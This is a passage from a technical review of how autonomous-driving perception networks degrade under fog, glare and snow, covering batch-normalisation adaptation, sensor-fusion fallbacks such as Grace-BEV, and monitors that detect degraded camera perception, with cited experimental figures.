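| 33% | 8 | 0 | 2 |
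| 25% | 6 | 0 | 2 |

With the stored standard deviation of 8, the edge vanishes once two thirds of the contrast is lost, although the filter still produces a reading. When a quarter of the contrast remains, the true standard deviation is 2, and using that value restores the original output. Fog also shifts averages. If a filter that responds to brightness has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in training, and fog raises the mean to 160, its normalised signal is 3 too high everywhere.

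Each filter can cut off abruptly, but a real network has thousands of filters with different cut-offs, so its overall accuracy may still decline gradually. Averaging over different vehicles smooths the detection curve in a similar way.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this cause in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They recalculated μ and σ from unlabelled corrupted images and left the rest of a trained ResNet-50 unchanged. Average accuracy on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network scores about 76% on clean photographs, so outdated statistics account for roughly a third of the lost accuracy. The method also improved all 25 network designs in a further comparison. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found large gains from the same method.

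Schneider and colleagues go further and argue that shifted statistics mostly explain the loss, partly because error rates rose almost linearly with the distance between old and new statistics. But this is a correlation, and correcting the statistics still left about two thirds of the loss. Networks built without batch normalisation also did only slightly better than the unadapted ResNet-50. Batch normalisation is therefore not the original source of the problem, though adjusting it is a convenient way to correct part of it.

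Recalculating the statistics while the system is running is a form of test-time adaptation. It needs no labels or retraining, but it does need enough suitable images. With n new images, Schneider and colleagues used the weighted average

μ = (N·μ_old + n·μ_new)/(N + n),

and the same for σ², where a larger N means more trust in the old statistics. With eight images and N = 32, the new statistics had a weight of 20% and accuracy reached 48.6%, most of the possible gain. A single image also helped when its weight was only 6%. When it had a weight of half, the mean corruption error rose from 77 to 118, on the scale where AlexNet scores 100.

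The images also have to share the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions and severities at random, the error rate barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%. They also advise shuffling the images so that the statistics reflect the corruption and not the objects in view. A car's camera can't do this because its last eight frames cover less than half a second of nearly the same scene. A plain concrete wall could lower the measured contrast much as fog does. A running average over a minute would cover more varied scenes but adapt too late to glare that appears within a second.

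In 2020, Schneider and colleagues found that larger pretraining removed the benefit of recalculating batch-normalisation statistics for some networks. They compared two copies of one network, one of them pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, nearly 3,000 times as many as ImageNet's 1.2 million. The pretraining lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6 to 51.7, and recalculating the statistics then changed it by only 0.1. For a larger network with the same pretraining, recalculating them raised the error from 45.7 to 47.3. These figures are now dated, and many newer networks, including most transformers, have no batch normalisation to adapt.

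### Narrow training data

The clearest way to test the effect of training data is to add one corruption to the training images and see which other corruptions the network then handles better. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues described earlier, networks trained on one kind of noise performed close to chance on another. This suggests that a network learns to handle each corruption separately.

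Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) disagree in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a network trained on clean images and trained it further, adding moderate noise to half of the images in each step. The benefit carried over to many corruptions that the network had not trained on. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. In a second method, a small network learned to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, while the classifier learned to resist it. According to Schneider and colleagues' comparison, the second method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.4%, about as much as recalculating the statistics. Combining it with recalculation raised accuracy to 58.0%, so their benefits overlap only partly.

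Yin and colleagues' results also favour varied training. They trained networks on all but one of a set of corruptions, at the same severity as the test. Accuracy on the omitted corruption rose from 54% to 90% for scattered wrong pixels and from 82% to 90% for low contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% for fog. The wrong-pixel test was not entirely new to the network, because the training set still included two other kinds of noise.

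The studies differ in noise strength, image size and training method, so none of these differences alone explains the disagreement. Narrow training data is still a well-supported cause, because changing only the training images produced large gains on the corruptions those images included. How much such training helps with an unfamiliar corruption has to be tested in each case.

### The drift towards a default output

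Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant rather than becoming erratic. The constant is close to the single output that would give the lowest average loss if used for every training image. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that output is the share of each class in the training set. If 70% of the training pictures show cars and 30% show trucks, a very unfamiliar picture should score about 0.7 for car and 0.3 for truck, whatever it shows.

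The pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by how well a simple classifier could tell the new data from the training data. Inside the networks, unfamiliar images produced signals that fitted the later layers' weights poorly and shrank from layer to layer, so the output came to depend on the network's built-in constants, such as b in the batch normalisation formula. When the researchers set the signal near the end of the network to zero, the output came close to the predicted default. This confirms what a network does once its signal has vanished, but the evidence that corruption shrinks the signal is observational, supported by a proof for a simplified type of network. Networks with and without batch normalisation showed similar trends.

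Kang and colleagues tested no driving detector, but their results imply how one would fail. A detector scores many candidate positions in every image, and most of them are empty. If one in 1,000 contains an object, the best constant score is 0.001. If engineers rebalance the training set so that one in four contains an object, it rises only to 0.25. Both scores are below a detection threshold of 0.50, so even if the detector's scores drift smoothly toward them, its list of objects abruptly becomes empty, which the planner treats as a clear road.

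Whether the default is cautious depends on what the network learned to predict. A network that estimates only the distance to the vehicle ahead drifts towards the average distance in its training data, say 40 metres, even if the vehicle is 15 metres away. If it also predicts its own uncertainty, it defaults to 40 metres with a wide margin of error, and a planner could slow down in response.

Kang and colleagues used this to make a classifier more cautious. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. They trained a network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class would score an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than 0, so the network's default was to decline. It declined more often as the images became less familiar, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never declined. The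 two scored similarly on familiar images, but the cautious network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

A driving system could use the same idea to choose its speed. Suppose 10% of training scenes have an obstacle ahead, the penalty for keeping speed in those scenes is 100 points, and the penalty for slowing down is always 1. Keeping speed then has an average penalty of 10 points, so the default is to slow down, but on a clear image the predicted penalty for keeping speed is close to zero. The idea works less well when a detector has to decide whether each candidate position contains an object. With one object per 1,000 positions, the penalty for a missed object would have to be about 1,000 times the penalty for a false detection before the default became "occupied".

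The drift is not reliable enough to be a safety mechanism by itself. In a network that estimated people's ages, blur moved the answers towards the default, but scattered wrong pixels strengthened the internal signal and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Geirhos and colleagues found that the preferred answers under strong distortion changed from "bottle" under noise to "dog" or "bird" under another distortion, and class frequencies don't fully explain these preferences. In a car, snow that resembles part of an object could therefore produce false detections instead of an empty road.

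### Restoring the image before detection

Instead of changing the detector, engineers can try to remove the fog from the image first. If the fog's brightness A, its density β and the distance x are known, the fog formula given earlier can be reversed:

J = A + (I − A)·e^(βx).

Restoring the contrast of a foggy image multiplies the sensor noise by the same factor as the contrast. In fog with an extinction coefficient β of 0.03 per metre, that factor is 4.5 at 50 metres and 20 at 100 metres. The signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, so an ideal detector gains nothing. Restoration can still help a network trained on clear images, because it makes the input more like those images. If that is the main benefit, it should largely disappear once the network has trained on fog.

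Recent experiments fit this prediction. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) tested drone detection. Detectors trained on clear images generally missed fewer drones when the fog was removed, but they usually still did worse than on clear images. Training with fog was more reliable, and removing the fog then helped less. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of methods for aerial images, found that the methods differed noticeably in how much they helped a detector trained on clear images, but much less when the detector had trained on dehazed images.

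Developers of restoration methods report better results. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) reports that its method improved detection on artificial and real bad-weather images. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) estimates fog density and sends the image to one of three networks, which saves computing time in light fog. It reports the largest detection gains in heavy fog. Both results come from developers testing their own methods, and an improvement over the untreated image does not show that restoration is better than training the detector on fog. In a summary of earlier work, *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) reports that restoring images first generally gives worse results than training directly on bad-weather images, largely because restoration can alter the features the detector needs. Direct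 training, however, requires images that cover many kinds of weather.

Restoration also delays detection because it takes computing time, and it can add false edges or halos. The drone study suggests that such errors matter most for distant objects, which cover only a few pixels. Glare is harder to correct than fog because saturated pixels contain no contrast to amplify. A restoration network can only fill the white area with something plausible, and if it fills in empty road, a car hidden by the glare will be missing from the clean image the detector receives. A degradation monitor that counts saturated pixels would have to use the original image, because restoration replaces those pixels.

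## Experiments that degrade or remove one sensor of several

When glare saturates a camera's pixels, a lidar or radar may still pick up the car ahead. Whether the driving system then detects that car depends on how its network combines the sensors' data. To test this, researchers train a detector with several sensors, switch one off or corrupt its data, and measure how much of its detection score remains.

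### How a detector combines camera and lidar data

A camera image shows the direction of an object but not its distance, while lidar records points with positions in three-dimensional space. Many detectors convert both to a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map of the area around the car seen from above. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a design of this kind that many later experiments use as their starting point.

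In the lidar half, a network turns the points into features, which are lists of numbers describing what is at each position, and flattens them onto the grid. The camera half must first estimate distances, which images lack. For each small region of an image, the network assigns a probability to each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the region's features at each distance along the line of sight, weighted by the probability. If it assigns 80% to 20 metres and 20% to 25 metres, a car's features appear at 80% strength in the grid cell 20 metres away and at 20% strength in the cell 25 metres away. Each cell then holds camera and lidar features side by side, and further layers merge them and detect objects.

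Liu and colleagues tested the design on nuScenes, a large set of street recordings from six cameras and a lidar. The design scored 57.6 mAP with lidar alone, 33.3 with cameras alone and 66.4 with both.

### How one sensor comes to dominate

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) retrained a detector they call BEVFusion-MIT, which combines cameras and lidar, and tested it with each sensor removed. It scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.2 without cameras and 0.0 without lidar. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same recordings, so the images contained useful information that the combined detector did not use.

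A simplified example shows how training can cause this. Suppose the camera evidence c and the lidar evidence l for a grid cell are each 1 if the sensor picks up a car and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes z = c + 5l − 3 and converts it into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A car that both sensors pick up scores 0.95. It still scores 0.88 without the camera but only 0.12 without the lidar, which is below a detection threshold of 0.50. Such unequal weights can arise because training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error. Lidar measures distance directly, so its weight grows first, and once the score is 0.95, little error is left to increase the camera's weight. Zhang and colleagues call this modality dominance and consider it one contributing factor.

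Unequal weights don't fully explain a score of 0.0, because mAP covers all confidence thresholds and a car scored at 0.12 still ranks above an empty cell scored at 0.05. The camera features may also have been in the wrong cells. Zhang and colleagues built an improved detector with two ways of placing camera features on the grid, one guided by lidar and one using images alone. With the lidar switched off, it scored 0.0 when forced to use the lidar-guided placement and 31.6 with the image-only placement. The original detector probably also relied on lidar for placement, in which case losing the lidar made its camera features unusable.

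Partial lidar loss lowers the average score less sharply. With the lidar's view limited to 120 degrees, a third of the full circle, BEVFusion-MIT kept 30% of its score. In a test that simulated half of the objects returning no lidar echo, it kept 51%. Both figures are about what one would expect if the detector worked normally where it had lidar points and found almost nothing elsewhere. The average therefore falls in proportion to the loss, as in graceful degradation, but an individual car outside the lidar's view disappears abruptly, even if it is clearly visible to a camera. Thinning out the points everywhere did less harm, and the detector kept 62% of its score with 4 laser beams instead of 32.

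### Training a fallback

The usual remedy is modality dropout, which randomly removes one type of sensor during training. Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar from a quarter of the training samples and the cameras from another quarter. This raised the score without lidar from 0.0 to 12.1 but lowered the score with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1.

Their own design, Grace-BEV, adds three things to dropout. The first is the second placement of camera features, which needs no lidar. A small network called the router computes the average and maximum of the lidar features and turns them into a number α between 0 and 1. The camera features that go forward are

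F = α·F_A + (1 − α)·F_B,

where F_A comes from the lidar-guided placement and F_B from the images-only one. A gate then multiplies every camera and lidar feature in every cell by its own number between 0 and 1, which lets the network suppress corrupted features in one part of the grid and keep good ones elsewhere.

The third addition is training in three phases. The first phase trains the images-only pathway without lidar, starting from a trained camera-only detector, so that the pathway works by itself before the lidar can dominate it. The second trains the router and gate with modality dropout while the networks that process images and lidar points stay fixed. The third trains everything together at a very low learning rate, again with dropout.

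The table compares Grace-BEV with other designs, using the mAP scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Both sensors | No cameras | No lidar | Lidar limited to 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 40.8 | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| with modality dropout only | 40.8 | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| with Grace-BEV | 42.0 | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 | 41.1 |
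| UniBEV | 72.7 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| CMT | 86.6 | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| MoME | 89.1 | 70.3 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 48.6 |
| MEFormer | 86.9 | 70.5 | 62.1 | 41.0 | 49.9 |

Without lidar, Grace-BEV scores about the same as the camera-only detector (32.6). It can therefore fall back on cameras, but its score drops by more than half, so a car relying on that fallback would probably have to slow down. Grace-BEV's main advantage over the others is its small size, with about half as many parameters as MEFormer, which scores 8 points higher without lidar. It also adds only 0.05 milliseconds to BEVFusion-MIT's processing time.

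UniBEV also uses a grid and has similar networks for both sensors. CMT belongs to what *ModalPatch* (2026) describes as the other main branch of fusion, which uses attention, a learned weighting, to gather the relevant features from each sensor for each candidate object. MoME and MEFormer take a model of CMT's size and add subnetworks specialised for sensor failures.

CMT was trained with the same dropout shares as Zhang and colleagues' dropout-only detector, yet scores 69.7 with both sensors, so dropout doesn't have to reduce accuracy in good conditions. *MambaFusion* (2026), which removed sensors with 15% probability in training, reports keeping 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. Grace-BEV keeps 93% without cameras and 48% without lidar.

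Some of the comparison versions may also have been undertrained. Without the first training phase, Grace-BEV scored only 23.4 with both sensors, less than the camera-only detector. It scored 41.6 when everything was trained in a single stage. Such low scores with intact data suggest that the comparisons overstate how much staged training contributes.

Zhang and colleagues changed the dropout shares while keeping the design fixed, so these results are better evidence of a cause. When training included no examples of lidar loss, the score without lidar fell from 32.8 to 5.2. When it included no examples of camera loss, the score without cameras fell from 63.6 to 34.8, well below the 56.2 of the original BEVFusion-MIT. So a second pathway and a gate are not enough unless the network was trained on the failure in question.

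The router's output, α, falls on average from 0.81 with clean data to only about 0.49 with no lidar, and its values for mild and severe damage overlap. Zhang and colleagues say that α is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability, so it could not serve as a degradation monitor by itself.

In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) propose a small add-on that corrects the merged features in an already trained detector. They report a gain of 4.4 mAP in low light, but only 1.2% when camera data are missing.

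### Two curves in simulated weather

Bad weather usually weakens sensors without switching them off. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on nuScenes-C, which adds simulated weather at five levels of severity. In the table, CenterPoint uses only lidar and DETR3D uses only cameras.

| Condition | Detector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | BEVFusion-MIT | 65.2 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
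| Sunlight | Lidar only | 56.7 | 56.1 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| Sunlight | Camera only | 32.1 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| Snow | BEVFusion-MIT | 59.4 | 48.8 | 28.1 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Snow | with Grace-BEV | 61.0 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 12.1 | 2.5 |
| Snow | Lidar only | 54.7 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| Snow | Camera only | 11.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In simulated sunlight, BEVFusion-MIT degrades gracefully, losing at most 5% of its remaining score from one severity level to the next. At level 5 it scores 56.3, about the same as with all cameras switched off. The simulation adds glare to the images but only a few false points to the lidar data, so the lidar keeps the score from falling further. The camera-only detector loses 42% between the first and last levels. BEVFusion-MIT's gradual decline is therefore mostly due to its lidar and is weak evidence of how well its cameras handle glare.

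In snow, the successive steps remove 18%, 42%, 75% and 93% of the remaining score, and from level 3 onwards the failure is abrupt. The simulated snow disturbs both sensors, so the lidar-only detector collapses as well. At level 4 the lidar-only detector still scores higher than BEVFusion-MIT, 11.9 against 7.0, so the combined detector would have done better without its cameras. Grace-BEV scores roughly the same as the lidar-only detector at that level, but no fallback helps much once both sensors have failed.

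The levels have no physical unit, so it is unclear how much real snow each one represents. Real snow also sticks to lenses and builds up over minutes, and a sensor's own processing reacts to it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real rain, snow and dirt involve such interactions and that their simulation doesn't test them.

In real recordings, other conditions change along with the weather. Simulated night leaves the lidar data untouched, and BEVFusion-MIT loses only 1.6 points between levels 1 and 5. In real nuScenes recordings, Liu and colleagues found that a lidar-only detector scored 62.8 by day and 35.4 at night. Darkness doesn't weaken lidar echoes, so the night recordings must be harder for another reason, such as the objects that appear in them. A camera-only detector fell from 33.7 to 13.5, keeping 40% of its daytime score, while the lidar detector kept 56%. Darkness itself may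 explain only the difference between those two percentages.

### Real weather and 4D radar

The K-Radar dataset contains about 35,000 frames of camera, lidar and 4D radar data from 58 sequences, some recorded in fog, rain, sleet or snow. A 4D radar measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed, and produces denser data than older car radars.

Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, used it to test one detector with different sensors missing. They first trained a separate network for each sensor and then kept those networks fixed, much like the first two phases of Grace-BEV. Their detector converts the features of all sensors to a common format and weights the sensors separately in each patch of the grid. They trained it on all seven combinations of the three sensors. The table gives its average precision for cars,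 with the same trained weights in every row.

| Sensors in use | Normal weather | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 78.8 | 74.2 | 65.8 |
| Camera, damaged lidar and radar | 58.8 | 52.3 | 58.2 |

The lidar's score is a quarter lower in heavy snow than in normal weather. Radar scores higher in snow, which must be due to differences between the scenes rather than the snow itself. In heavy snow, radar alone slightly outperforms lidar alone, and the two together score about 9 points higher than either, which is good evidence that they miss different objects. Performance in these recordings is far from the collapse seen in simulated snow, but the recordings can't be matched to a simulated level without a common measure of snowfall.

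The camera adds almost nothing here and scores only 14.9 by itself in normal weather. Paek and Kong call it the weak part of their system. They use a single front camera whose network was trained only on normal and overcast scenes, so the result is a poor guide to what a good camera system would contribute.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used the same dataset to study when a camera helps. They sorted the sequences by how much snow, rain or fog hid the camera's view. Then they added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF. The scores are average precision for cars in bird's-eye view.

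| Detector | Clear view | Partly hidden | Fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The camera improved both detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, when its view was clear, but when its view was fully hidden, it lowered L4DR's score by 3.4 points and 3D-LRF's by 8. A reliability map removed nearly all of this loss. The map gives each region of the image a value R between 0 and 1, and the detector multiplies the camera features there by 0.2 + 0.8R, so features in a region with R = 0 keep a fifth of their strength.

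When Park and colleagues trained the map R only to reduce detection errors, L4DR's overall score dropped from 78.6 to 76.4. Their own method uses images labelled as clear or fully hidden to train a network to estimate how well camera features should agree with lidar and radar features at the same place. This estimated agreement is the training target for R. With this method and some tolerance for misaligned sensors, the score rose to 82.0.

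These numbers are less certain than they look. Park and colleagues retrained 3D-LRF without a camera and got a score of 36.0 in heavy snow, whereas Paek and Kong list 64.1 for the same design and measure. That gap is larger than most of the effects in the table. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also notes that many tests of lidar and radar fusion use the same types of weather in training and testing, so they don't show how a detector performs in weather it wasn't trained on. K-Radar also has no category for sun glare.

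### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla stopped using radar for its driving software in 2021 and relies on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks are the only route to a general solution. The head of the robotaxi company Waymo, however, says full autonomy needs more than cameras, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Jalopnik also favors using radar, arguing that the conditions that impair Tesla's cameras have little effect on it.

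Detection theory partly supports Musk's point about noise. A second sensor can make detection worse, but only if the sensors are weighted wrongly, and the right weights change with the conditions. If a camera and a radar have detectabilities d_C and d_R, in the sense of d′ used earlier, and their noise is independent, a detector that weights each sensor by its current signal strength reaches a combined d′ of √(d_C² + d_R²), which is never lower than that of the better sensor. A detector that always weights them equally reaches only (d_C + d_R)/√2. At a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, with the camera at 6 and the radar at 1, equal weights reduce detection to 89%, from 99% with the camera alone. If glare blinds the camera and the radar is at 5, equal weights give 43%, compared with 90% for the radar alone.

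Park and colleagues' results fit this well, although they added a blocked camera to lidar and radar, the reverse of Tesla's case. In Paek and Kong's test, adding radar to the camera raised the score in normal weather from 14.9 to 49.1, but a weak camera has the most to gain. Their radar was also a 4D model, which is finer than the older kind. Musk may have been right about the radar and fusion software Tesla had at the time, but his statement includes no measurements, and it doesn't follow that a better radar with adaptive weights would add noise.

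Other sensors can provide a fallback when only the cameras fail. BEVFusion-MIT kept 84% of its score without any cameras, even though it had not been trained for that loss. But it scored 0.0 without lidar, while a camera-only detector would have scored 32.6. Adding a sensor can therefore create a new way to fail, and in weather that degrades every sensor at once, the fallback sensors may fail too.

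These data are a weaker test of whether vision suffices. The camera-only detectors score far below those with lidar, but they are research models that use small images, and their scores depend heavily on estimating distance, which lidar measures directly. Liu and colleagues' camera-only version beat a lidar-only one by 56.6 to 48.6 on a different task, mapping lanes, crossings and drivable areas. None of these experiments compares a strong camera system with and without radar in real glare, which would be the most relevant test.

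Human drivers show only that vision can be enough for driving when there is something to see, and they slow down or stop when there isn't. No network can restore what saturated pixels have lost, so a camera-only system in glare can rely on earlier frames or another camera only for a moment. It then has to slow down or hand over to the driver, which it will do only if it detects that its images are no longer usable.

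## Tests of whether a system can tell that its perception has degraded

A detector already gives each object a confidence score. If these scores fell as accuracy fell, low scores would be the most convenient sign that perception had become unreliable.

### Why confidence can stay high as accuracy falls

A classifier's confidence comes from comparing the evidence for different classes. If the classes are car and truck, the network computes a number z that is positive when the evidence favours "car", and its confidence in "car" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This formula doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training images. Fog may weaken the evidence for both classes and still leave z high, because a blurred outline can look a little like a car and not at all like a truck.

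Engineers often correct the confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score, z, by a constant T. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. Suppose the network gives clear images a z of 4, which means 98% confidence, but only 92% of its answers are right. A T of 1.64 lowers the confidence to 92%. If fog then reduces z to 3.5 and accuracy to 65%, the corrected confidence is still 89%.

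Expected calibration error (ECE) measures such gaps. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/N)·|acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are right and conf_m their average confidence. Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and 400 have 60%. If 85% of the first group and 55% of the second are right, the ECE is 5 percentage points. If fog lowers these shares to 60% and 40% while confidence stays the same, it is 26 points.

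*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how the expected calibration error (ECE) of image classifiers changes under distribution shift, using 16 types of corruption at five strengths. The team believed this was the first rigorous large-scale comparison. Both accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low for weak corruption, but the ECE rose significantly for strong corruption.

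Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting values, had the lowest ECE under strong corruption. If one network is 95% confident in "car" and another is 95% confident in "truck", the average is about 50% for each. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better than the ordinary network under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come from its size alone.

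These experiments are old, but the problem persists. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit-reading network had an ECE of 1.5 points on images like those it was trained on and 16.2 points on digits from another collection. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that distribution shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the object's class and size. Recalibration normally requires labelled images from the new conditions, which a car entering a fog bank does not have.

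### A missed object leaves no box to inspect

Object detectors have a further problem, because they give no score to an object they miss. Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on the bad-weather and night images of ACDC (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, 2026). The table shows results for three of them. Under mAP50, a box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the object is above 0.5.

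| Detector | mAP50, clear day | mAP50, night | ECE, clear day | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 31.7 | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 27.8 | 20.2 points | 25.6 points |
| DETR | 28.0 | 10.4 | 43.8 points | 57.9 points |

YOLO11m lost more than half of its detection score at night, yet its ECE improved slightly. This can happen because ECE averages only over the boxes a detector draws, so missed objects do not affect it. About 75% of YOLO11m's pedestrian boxes were correct by day and 74% at night, but the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55% to 36%. The pedestrians it still found at night were probably the better-lit ones, which would keep the confidence scores of their boxes high.

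The low ECE may also be due to boxes with scores near zero. Detectors can output many of these, almost all of them wrong, and because their low scores are well calibrated, they can dominate the average. The day and night images also come from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop in mAP50. DETR scored so low even by day that its results are a poor guide to what its design can do.

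*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises two earlier studies that fit this pattern. In one, a detector's errors on unfamiliar street images were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores on Foggy Cityscapes, but the detector still located objects less accurately in fog.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a detector's low confidence indicates that it has missed something. They ran a lidar detector on nuScenes recordings and marked a frame as failing if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. They scored each alarm by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing frame gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen good one. An alarm based on low confidence scored 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because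 busy scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects detected with high confidence.

Driving models that answer in words do not necessarily reveal the problem either, as GPT-4o's answers to black images in DriveBench showed.

### Monitors that examine the image

One alternative is to check the image itself, independently of the detector's output. Software can look for a blocked lens by checking whether an area of the image has changed from a clean reference image. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tests an alarm of this kind for surveillance cameras. In one stress test, the alarm caught 92.5% of the events at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. On another set of recordings, it caught 67% of covered lenses within the conditions it was designed for, but less than 2% outside them.

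The alarm also produced no false alerts in nine hours of ordinary footage. At 95% confidence, that is still compatible with a rate of one false alert every three hours. Detecting degradation is harder with a car's camera, because the background changes constantly and there is no fixed clean image for comparison.

*VALISENS* (2025) describes a monitor for car cameras that classifies dirt, ice, a fogged lens, bad weather and permanent sensor defects. In a separate test of whether such conditions affect a detector, its mAP fell from 65 to 54 and then to 28 as the camera's condition worsened in two steps.

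A monitor can also estimate how severe each problem is. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity s_i of 12 kinds of degradation from a single image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines them into a health index,

H = Π_i (1 − s_i)^(k_i),

where k_i is larger for more dangerous problems. It is 1.30 for fog, 1.65 for glare and 1.84 for a covered lens. At a severity of 0.3, fog alone gives an index of 0.63 and glare alone 0.56, while the two together give 0.35. Aher calls anything below 0.6 critical. The fog estimate is close to a visibility reading, but in arbitrary units instead of metres.

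With the alert set at an index of 0.8, the warning came 0.47 severity units before the detector YOLOv8 failed, on average across the seven kinds of degradation that made it fail. How much time this gives depends on how fast conditions change. If glare rises steadily from nothing to its maximum in one second, the warning comes about half a second before failure, whereas in fog that thickens steadily to its maximum over ten minutes, it comes nearly five minutes before.

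The long lead can produce needless alerts, because the index already falls to 0.8 at a fog severity of 0.16. If the detector keeps working until a severity of 0.6, the alert is on for most of that range without any failure. The severities also come from artificially degraded clear images, so it is uncertain how they relate to real fog or glare.

### When bad visibility and failing perception differ

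In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m scored 68.2 on clear images and 68.8 on images of real fog. A perfect fog classifier would have raised an alert on all 490 foggy images, even though the detector's average score had not fallen. But YOLO11m's score for pedestrians had dropped by 10%, and a monitor that predicted only the average score would not have detected this loss.

Perception can also fail in good visibility, for example when a grey van stands in front of a grey wall. An image monitor does not flag this failure, because neither the camera nor the weather is at fault. It also does not show whether the detector was trained on fog, which may greatly affect how many vehicles the detector misses.

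Williams's proposed models of detection probability could connect the two. Such a model can work without a bounding box, because it can estimate how likely the system would be to detect a car at a given place if one were there. If the system would have only a 40% chance of detecting a dark car 60 metres ahead, an empty list of objects is weak evidence that the road is empty. Williams has not tested this idea as a monitor.

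In *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*, Ma and Aelterman adjust the scores of existing detections according to the measured intensity of lens flare, which improves the ranking of those detections. Their method cannot add a box for a car that the detector has missed entirely.

### Unfamiliar images and disagreement

Out-of-distribution scores measure how much an input differs from the training data. A simple version stores the network's internal features for many training images, then uses the distance from a new image's features to their nearest stored neighbours as the score.

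*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three such scores could identify everyday photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed a person. Their AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. On six sets of more unusual images, including sketches, paintings and bad weather, the best of the three averaged 0.69.

The difference makes sense because many missed people are small or partly hidden in otherwise familiar scenes. An unusual building may produce a high score without making it harder to detect people in front of it. Out-of-distribution scores are therefore more useful for detecting a large change in conditions than for finding individual misses.

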